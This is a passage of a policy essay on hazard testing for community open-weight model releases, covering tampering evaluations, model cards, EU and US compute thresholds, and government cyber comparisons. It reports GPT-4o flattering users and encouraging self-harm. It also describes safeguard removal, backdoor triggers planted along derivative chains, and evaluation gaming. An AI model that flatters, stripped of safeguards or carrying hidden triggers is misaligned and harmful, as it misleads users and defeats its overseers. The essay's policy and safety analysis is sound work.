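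This argument is about who should test, and it assumes that tests are valuable. It is strongest for groups that release their data and methods as fully as Prime Intellect does. Its weakness is that outside testing starts only after release, and a group could fix much of that by giving outside testers the weights a few weeks before everyone else. EleutherAI made the argument first, but when it built Deep Ignorance, it measured the models' hazardous knowledge itself.

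### Testing duties favour firms that can pay

A hazard test costs roughly the same regardless of the developer's size. If governments required every developer to run one and report the results, the largest companies would barely notice the expense, while some small groups might stop publishing models. Control of AI would then stay with the companies that helped write the rules. People who make this argument see that concentration as a danger in itself, perhaps a greater one than misuse.

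Nous Research sets out most of these steps. It warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out, and suspects that some large companies deliberately confuse hypothetical catastrophes with the question of whether a chatbot may say controversial things. It asks left-leaning readers how they would feel if Donald Trump controlled AI licences, and right-leaning readers how they would feel if Kamala Harris decided what counts as misinformation. EleutherAI described the alarm over language models as close to "security theatre", because large companies could put a model behind a paid service at almost no expense and claim to have made the world safer.

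Kapoor and colleagues offer some support for the economic part of the argument. They estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, which already keeps many developers out. They expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on these models, but not among suppliers of chips and computing power.

The argument holds only if the duty is uniform, compulsory and expensive compared with training the model. A law could exempt weak models or set lighter duties for small developers. The kind of duty also matters. Nous Research's essay argues against licences, which would let a government forbid a release. A duty to report a benchmark score would leave that decision with the developer.

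None of this is a reason to avoid voluntary testing. Nous Research, which announced that it had raised $90 million, could oppose every proposed law and still run a proxy benchmark on the next Hermes model.

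## The case that open weights need more testing than closed models

Casper and colleagues, 22 researchers from universities, non-profits, companies and AISI, argue that a group that publishes its weights needs to know more about its model beforehand than a company that keeps the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, the group loses almost every chance to correct a mistake. Others use the same open access as an argument for skipping hazard tests, since anyone else can run them.

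In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the tests themselves. They argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. Casper co-wrote both papers, so the second adds little independent support for the position.

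An open model needs more testing than an equally capable closed one, but GPT-6.2 Astra still needs far more than GPT-J because it is much more capable. Casper and colleagues want a balance of open and closed models, and they worry that a backlash after some serious harm would deprive the public of the benefits of open ones.

### What a publisher gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, because users can download the weights and run their own copies. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

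After launch, a closed developer can also check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and cut off accounts that break its rules. Nous Research cannot see what people do with Hermes 4 on their own machines. A community group therefore probably gets most of its first-hand knowledge of the harm its model could do from tests before release.

Closed developers can tolerate a weak safeguard because they have others behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe three technical layers: training the model to behave safely, filtering the product's inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Once the weights are published, downloaders control the filtering and the developer can no longer do most of the monitoring, so nearly everything depends on training. Training is also a weak safeguard. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn"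 dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Bengio and colleagues, who include Casper, call the safeguards for open-weight models immature.

Open models also tend to have more contributors than closed ones. INTELLECT-3 started as Zhipu AI's base model, was trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek R1, and was then trained further by Prime Intellect. Anyone can now alter it and publish the result. Casper and colleagues point out that a single participant in such a chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and that it becomes hard to tell who is accountable.

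The timing of a test therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. But a test can change the outcome only if the group would respond to a bad result by delaying the release, retraining the model or keeping the weights private. A group that would publish regardless could still warn others about what it found, but this is much less useful.

A group that releases a model in stages can recover part of what it gives up by publishing the weights. It might offer the model through its own service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Nous Research has already run a chatbot, so it could try this without building much. Casper and colleagues also mention letting outsiders fine-tune a model that the developer still hosts. They note that a developer using this as a trial would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse, so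 attackers would have little reason to disguise what they were doing.

### What a test of the released version misses

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. This gap shows how far a test of the released version understates what an attacker could get. The researchers used several methods to strip safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tested their biochemical and cyber abilities. Dangerous abilities grew substantially once the safeguards were gone, and the gap was wider in larger models. A likely reason is that larger models know more, so their refusals conceal more.

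The finding is directly relevant to Hermes, because Nous Research built its largest model on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But an ordinary biology benchmark would come closer to showing what an attacker could get from Hermes 4 as released than it would for gpt-oss, because Hermes 4 has fewer refusals to remove. The same is true of EleutherAI's early models, which have none.

An attacker can also teach any openly released model something new. Casper and colleagues say that abusers may not need harmful training data to do harm. Researchers have raised models' scores well above the advertised level with a few training examples and repeated rounds of reasoning. Casper and colleagues call such unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that nobody understands it well for open-weight models. A group's test result therefore describes what people could do with the weights at the time,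 and it will become outdated as methods improve.

The clearest evidence that people exploit open weights in this way comes from image generation. Casper et al. and Bengio et al. both report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence for language models is thinner. People have published many versions without safeguards, and researchers have found some trained specifically for malicious tasks, but this shows demand more than harm, and it does not show that anyone has used one to make a biological weapon.

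### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues checked the documents of ten popular model families to see whether developers report safeguards that suit open weights. Using Hugging Face's download figures as of 15 October 2025, they took the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a foundation model that year and chose each one's most popular 2025 model. They then recorded how much space each developer gave to five kinds of safeguard. The table shows the two kinds that at least one developer mentioned.

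| Model family | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
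| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation, but that count is a little generous, because some of the six describe safety training at a later stage, not the filtering of pretraining text that seems to resist tampering best. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or provenance methods, such as watermarks that help people trace a model's copies and descendants. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that people often use for deepfakes. Two of those models' developers gave data curation a few sentences, and none mentioned any of the other methods.

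The table records only what developers disclosed. Casper and colleagues write that "no mention" does not imply that a developer did nothing, and they did not judge the quality of what developers reported. They suggest that developers may not be using these safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. The table also leaves out safeguards that also apply to closed models, including ordinary hazard tests. Google could have tested Gemma 3 thoroughly for biological knowledge, and the table would still list "no mention" under tampering.

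The sample is based on downloads, which favours big companies, and does not include Nous Research, Prime Intellect or EleutherAI. Its only entry resembling a community release is LLaDA-8B, from a research group at Renmin University of China. The table matters to smaller groups mainly because they build on the model families in it. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from Zhipu AI's (also called Z.AI) GLM-4.5-Air, and Nous Research built the smallest Hermes 4 from Qwen3. Neither Zhipu nor Qwen's developer reports a tampering evaluation for these families, so Prime Intellect and Nous Research could not have relied on one.

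Paskov and colleagues reviewed a larger and later sample of 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They compared each developer's evaluation practices with the "proportional evaluation" approaches they recommend for open weights. One family fulfilled all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none. RAND's summary, which gives this count, does not define the four approaches or name the family that fulfilled them. The most likely candidate is gpt-oss, the only family in the earlier table with a tampering evaluation, but that is a guess. The count is good evidence that developers of open-weight models rarely test in the way Paskov and colleagues recommend. It is weak evidence about community groups in particular, because it does not separate small groups from large companies.

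### What better model cards would contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026, from the perspective of people who download a model and build on it. Of these models, 498 had a model card, 376 had fields specifically about safety, and 256 had cards with at least one keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

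These numbers look much better than the 2.2% of usable models with risk documentation in the 2024 study of Hugging Face as a whole. But popular models naturally get more careful cards, and a keyword search counts a vague warning the same as a detailed test. Within the 500, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety terms in a model's card (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using such terms more often than Alibaba's Qwen team.

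Chae and colleagues have two main complaints about the cards' contents. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what they tested, what went wrong, or under what conditions the safeguards failed. They also rarely explain which other models shaped theirs, for instance by generating its training data or judging its answers. Someone who builds on the model cannot tell where its refusals and other behavior came from, or whether it inherited a fault.

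They propose a "safety card" to fill these gaps. A developer would disclose:

- the model's heritage, including its base model, any synthetic training data and the models that produced it;
- how the developer aligned the model, including any feedback from other AI systems;
- how the model behaved under realistic misuse, such as requests framed as role-play or harmful requests spread over several turns, and its known failures.

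The first two items would take Nous Research and Prime Intellect little extra work, since their reports already disclose most of this information. The third would require new work, because Nous Research's role-play prompts for Hermes 4 were about harmless fiction.

Their proposal is weaker support for hazard testing than its title suggests. Quantitative safety benchmarks are optional in the template, and Chae and colleagues treat them as secondary to information about where a model came from. A group could fill in the card carefully and still not know how much information about pathogens its model can provide. Chae and colleagues also want developers to adopt acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses, and write them into licences. Only 106 of the 500 models had such a policy, and common licences such as Apache 2.0 do not accommodate one. These policies might influence companies that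 build products on a model, but they would do little to deter a poisoner, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open models usually lack practical ways to detect violations.

Chae and colleagues anticipate the complaint that compulsory disclosure burdens small developers and informs nobody. They reply that consumer labels often fail because ordinary buyers ignore them, whereas people who read model cards have technical skills. They still recommend a short list of items over an exhaustive one. They also warn that if developers do not document risks voluntarily, governments may impose heavier requirements, which ought to interest groups as worried about regulation as Nous Research. They list whether any of this reduces misuse as an open question and expect cause and effect to be hard to establish.

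### A duty to test without a standard test

Casper and colleagues call tampering evaluations necessary for a full assessment of an open model's risks, but they concede that there is no standard way to run one. Testers disagree about which unit to use. They can count an attacker's training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and a model that looks robust on one measure may look fragile on another. Results also change with the learning rate, the training data and the method of attack, and trying every combination would cost too much.

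Estimating the worst case is even harder. Most research studies attacks by further training, but merging a model with another, removing some of its connections or storing its weights at lower precision can also weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can build a meaningful barrier, since an attacker might run thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars.

Published results show the weakness of current methods. Developers of new safeguards often report that these survive thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps, but when other teams attack the same kinds of safeguards, the best hold for only several hundred. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, and offers a common set of attacks and measurements to replace the current patchwork. It may eventually provide the missing standard, though it needs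 wide use before anyone can rely on it to compare models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study shows how much testing still depends on judgement, even at a company with plenty of staff and computing power. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. One concerned ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology evaluations on which models had not yet beaten the baseline, so METR thought it could largely decide whether a model counted as High.

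These problems limit what a testing requirement could achieve. If a law required developers to show that their models withstand tampering, a developer could pass by testing against a weak attack. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that the lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

A tampering test is also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a small team retrains its model and finds that it can now plan a dangerous experiment, the finding holds even if the method was crude. If the team finds nothing, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. OpenAI's reassuring result was fairly credible because the company could argue that few abusers would match its own researchers. Prime Intellect or EleutherAI could make that claim with less confidence, and a volunteer group with few resources could hardly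 make it at all.

A more defensible duty would be to report what the group tried: the attack, the amount of training and data, the computing power used, and the hazard tests run before and after. Readers could then judge how much to trust a good result. A group releasing a derivative model could also run the same attack on the base model and publish both scores. A weak attack would probably make both scores too low, so the difference between them should be more trustworthy than either score alone.

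The unsolved problems with tampering do not excuse a group from running simpler tests. A proxy benchmark can be gamed, but it has fixed questions and an established scoring method. Casper and colleagues' argument supports running at least such a benchmark before release, then adding a modest tampering test and describing its limits. It gives much less support for penalising a group that fails to estimate the worst case, which even the best-funded laboratories cannot do rigorously. Developers are still funding basic research on the question. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites work on whether filtering data reduces hazardous uplift, and whether safety training can survive both deliberate attacks and ordinary further training.

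Existing rules mostly don't cover these groups. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models above a certain amount of training computation, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. By the common rule of thumb that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, would have needed about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. According to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the US government has started a voluntary safety review of AI models that apparently excludes open-weight ones. If so, US policy is the opposite of what Casper and colleagues' argument implies.

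A duty to test every open release would be hard to meet because there are so many. People upload new models to Hugging Face every day, many of them small variations on existing ones, and retraining each one to see what capabilities it could gain would take a great deal of computing power. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem and say the infrastructure for it has yet to be built.

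## The case for testing in proportion to capability and means

A group should test its model more when the model could plausibly do more harm, but the tests should not cost more than the group can reasonably afford. This is a middle view between skipping hazard tests and testing every open release as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Paskov and colleagues based their criteria for open-weight models on the same idea. Lawmakers have adopted a cruder version, in which duties depend mainly on how much computing power was used to train the model.

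### Suitable, necessary and balanced

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy paper in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) give the most precise version of the middle view. They start from proportionality, a principle of EU law that limits what regulators may demand. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for AI models, though they write in a personal capacity.

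Under this principle, a required evaluation must pass three tests. It must be suitable, meaning that it tells the regulator enough about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for this:

- realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information;
- sensitive: it can detect changes in performance, so it is neither too easy nor hopelessly hard;
- specific: it measures something that matters to the particular threat;
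- rigorous: it gives valid and repeatable results.

The evaluation must also be necessary. It fails this test if another evaluation would be at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation, and how far it intrudes on the developer's business.

Finally, a testing requirement must be balanced, so that its burden does not clearly outweigh what the regulator learns. The balance depends partly on the model's risk and the developer's size and capacity. If nobody has estimated the risk yet, Mougan and colleagues would look at early signs, including whether the model is openly available. They would also consider how far a developer caused its own constraints. For example, a group that schedules its launch for the week after training ends would have a weak excuse for lacking time.

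They recommend starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one, so the tester can stop. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the tester moves on to more realistic tasks, with longer runs and more tools, until the risk estimate is reliable enough. The precautionary principle in EU law is a reason not to stop early.

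### Trying the test on INTELLECT-3

Mougan and colleagues illustrate their method with an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They do not discuss community releases, but INTELLECT-3 is a good one to apply the method to, because Prime Intellect trained it to repair real GitHub projects and reported no cyber test.

LiveCodeBench, which Prime Intellect did run, is too far removed from this threat to be a suitable test. The paper compares three benchmarks that are closer to it. In HonestCyberEval, the model sees the section of code that contains a deliberately inserted flaw. Real attackers don't get this help, but the benchmark is self-contained and cheap to run. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more of the attack, but the tester has to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym has the largest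 and most varied set of flaws, and appears to be the most expensive to run.

The necessity test does not select one of these over the others, since each can provide a level of information that the others cannot provide with fewer resources. It does rule out wasteful testing, so Prime Intellect would have no reason to build its own cyber exercise if it could learn as much from HonestCyberEval.

The open weights and the agent training are both reasons for more testing. DeepSeek V3.2's higher programming score is a reason for slightly less, since people could already download that model. Prime Intellect already had the processors and isolated environments that a cyber test needs, so HonestCyberEval would have been a small addition.

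A proportionate plan would begin by running that benchmark on INTELLECT-3, with any refusals trained out, and on GLM-4.5-Air for comparison. If INTELLECT-3 failed almost everything, even when shown the flawed code, Prime Intellect could publish the score and stop testing. Success would be only a weak sign of danger, but it would justify moving on to BountyBench and perhaps CyberGym. If both models did equally well, Prime Intellect could argue that its release added little risk.

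Mougan and colleagues do not give a score at which to stop testing. They treat the minimum amount of information that a test must provide as an open research question and accept that the final balance needs a value judgement, so two careful teams could reasonably stop at different points. The principle also restrains regulators and puts no duty on developers, so a group that the law does not regulate would be following it voluntarily.

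### Opening models by degrees

A developer can also match how openly it releases a model to the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe.

Most models could remain open to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could limit downloads of the weights to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

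They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and they propose no numbers themselves. They complain that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another freely publishes a similar one. They compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged for possible weapons risk, with DeepSeek's R1, whose updated version scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks reveal little about weapons knowledge, so the comparison is better evidence of inconsistent standards than of equal danger.

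Most community models would probably stay in the open tier. Özcan and colleagues say that developers need not withdraw existing models, many of which may count as low-risk. The middle tiers would be awkward for small groups, which would have to check applicants and maintain secure systems. A single leak of the weights would defeat the purpose of restricting access. Özcan and colleagues admit that these arrangements need continuing investment, and suggest that developers who care about openness could also help people use existing open models instead of always releasing stronger ones.

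They also warn that publishing training data and code along with the weights gives attackers more to work with. This would count against Prime Intellect and EleutherAI, which publish more than most. EU law does almost the opposite and reduces the duties of developers who publish more.

### The EU's two levels

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

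The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider is usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation must include evaluation results, but hazard tests are not compulsory at this level.

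Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative and from the documentation duties, which would otherwise require them to record hazard results. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. They may charge for optional support. Licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users do not qualify, and a derivative model could inherit such a clause from its base model's licence.

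The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The open-source exemption no longer applies. A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark scores, that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so an unusually capable community release could come under these duties.

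The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

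### Hermes 4 and the one-third rule

Nous Research and Prime Intellect mostly modify other companies' models, so their position depends on when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's indicative rule, a modifier becomes a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Its *General FAQ* gives the same fraction and describes such cases as exceptional.

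For dense large language models, which use all their parameters for every token, the guidelines use the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Teknium and colleagues trained Hermes 4 405B on about 56 billion tokens (9,000 steps with batches of 384 samples, each 16,384 tokens long). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion.

| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
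|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, by Meta | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training into Hermes 4, by Nous Research | 405 billion | 56 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The modification took about 0.4% of the original compute. To reach a third of the original compute, Nous Research would have had to train on 5 trillion tokens, about 90 times as many as it did. Under the Commission's rule, Nous Research is not the provider of Hermes 4 405B.

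The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, and these lead to the same conclusion. Nous Research used 71,616 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip can perform roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at half capacity, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is about 3 × 10²³ operations, still less than 1% of Llama's compute.

If a modifier cannot find or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. INTELLECT-3 could exceed the second threshold, about 3.3 × 10²². Applying the formula to its 106 billion parameters and 220 billion tokens of worked examples gives about 1.4 × 10²³. This overestimates the compute used on the worked examples, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it also leaves out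 the reinforcement learning.

Comparing tokens avoids the problem with the parameters. The worked examples alone would exceed a third of the original only if Zhipu had trained the base model on fewer than 660 billion tokens. This is very unlikely, since the much smaller INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion. Prime Intellect is therefore probably not the provider, although the reinforcement learning adds some uncertainty. Even if it were, its duties would cover only its own changes and would not include hazard tests unless the original model posed systemic risk.

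EleutherAI trains its own models, so the one-third rule does not help it, but its models are small. Each Deep Ignorance model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. This took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a quarter of the Commission's 10²³ threshold. When the Commission chose that threshold, it also set aside models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

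### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate developers of "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three states' definitions materially identical.

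New York's RAISE Act, which followed California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires all frontier developers to publish a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. Unlike California, New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. EleutherAI does not need that exemption, and could not use it because it is a non-profit institute, not a university.

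From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and will go further than the other two states by also making them pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

It is less clear how these laws treat someone who retrains another company's model. In the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the compute for a frontier model includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, a group that fine-tunes a model must also count the compute that earlier developers used. This makes no difference to Hermes 4 405B, whose combined total is about 3.7 × 10²⁵, a little more than a third of the threshold. For INTELLECT-3 to exceed the threshold, Zhipu would have had to train the underlying model on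 more than 150 trillion tokens, even if the model used all its parameters for every token. But the wording could matter once someone publishes the weights of a model above 10²⁶.

The table shows which of the groups' models would be covered.

| Rule | Nous Research | Prime Intellect | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Hermes 4 405B: no; modification far below one third | INTELLECT-1: no, at about 6 × 10²²; INTELLECT-3: probably not | Deep Ignorance: no, at about 2.3 × 10²² |
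| EU duties for systemic risk | No; Meta is the provider of the original | No, unless the Commission designated a model | No, unless the Commission designated a model |
| California, New York and Illinois | No; below 10²⁶ even with Llama's compute included | No; below 10²⁶, with claimed revenue also below $500 million | No; below 10²⁶ |

### Compute as a stand-in for hazard

Lawmakers favor compute thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training begins. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and developers could game them. But the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and compute is an even weaker proxy for hazard.

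In the guidelines' own calculations, training a model with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which puts the model above the general-purpose threshold. INTELLECT-1 has nearly 17 times as many parameters but falls below the threshold. More training data does improve a small model, but the smaller model is unlikely to be the more dangerous of the two.

Small modifications can also have large effects, including removing a model's main safeguard. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification using more than a third of the original training compute will change the risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller ones. Yet Nous Research used only 0.4% of Llama's original compute to make it far more willing to answer. The attack that undid circuit breaking in Deep Ignorance used less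 than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining.

Developers can also gain capability from a stronger model without adding its training compute to their own total, as Prime Intellect did by training INTELLECT-3 on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The guidelines don't require a developer to count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data or to train a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate. New York's original act covered models trained by such imitation, known as distillation, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version left them out.

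Specialist biology models could fall outside the guidelines for a different reason. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the weather, however much compute was used to train them. A DNA model like Evo 2 would probably be excluded too, even though it may be closer to a biological threat than a chatbot of the same size.

People who worry about regulation have the opposite complaint. A fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year, so a threshold that covers only the largest developers today will cover smaller ones later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Commission can adjust the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It listed a review of the compute threshold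 among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### The releases that fall below the line

Supporters of more testing object that, the way lawmakers apply proportion, none of the three groups has to run hazard tests. One example is Hermes 4 405B, which Nous Research made by further training a Meta model. Meta trained the original with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because the model came out before August 2025. Nous Research has no duty to evaluate its own version, so nobody is required to check whether the further training changed the model's hazardous abilities.

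Regulators have a reason to leave small releases alone because their staff is limited. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the Commission to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. The argument is persuasive for models like GPT-J but weaker for derivatives of the largest open models, which start with most of the original model's knowledge.

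Taking the tester's means into account is also open to objection, because a model that can help a poisoner is equally dangerous whether a volunteer or a rich company publishes it. Mougan and colleagues partly answer this objection by treating an evaluation that provides less than a minimum level of information as unsuitable, however little the developer can afford. Limited means can therefore justify a cheaper test only if it meets that minimum.

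The EU could narrow the gap without treating everyone who modifies a model as a full provider. It could require anyone who commercially releases a derivative of a systemic-risk model to publish the results of one cheap hazard test, run on both the original and the new version. Nous Research could easily do this. The rule would also cover many small companies whose changes have nothing to do with biology or hacking, and regulators would have to decide whether catching an occasional model like Hermes justified the paperwork for the rest.

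## Does a community release add hazard that its makers should measure?

Requiring one cheap test on both an original model and its retrained version would justify the paperwork only if retraining sometimes adds dangerous ability. Neither the Hermes 4 report nor the main text of the INTELLECT-3 report includes that comparison, and government testers of open-weight models have concentrated on much stronger ones. The indirect evidence suggests that the two groups' releases so far added little hazard, mainly because people could already download better models. It also suggests that further training can add considerable cyber skill, so the same reasoning may not apply to the next releases.

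### How far open models trail in cyber

The most careful public comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI took two candidates for the strongest open-weight model at cyber, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, looked for closed models with similar results, and counted the months between the releases.

AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones requiring ten years of cybersecurity experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then ran the models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost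 seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to elicit capabilities, so it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. It also warns against drawing conclusions about fields other than cyber.

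Open models' lower prices partly offset their lag. At advertised rates, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may succeed even with a model that usually fails.

Open models have improved since. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on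 about half of the 41 flaws. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

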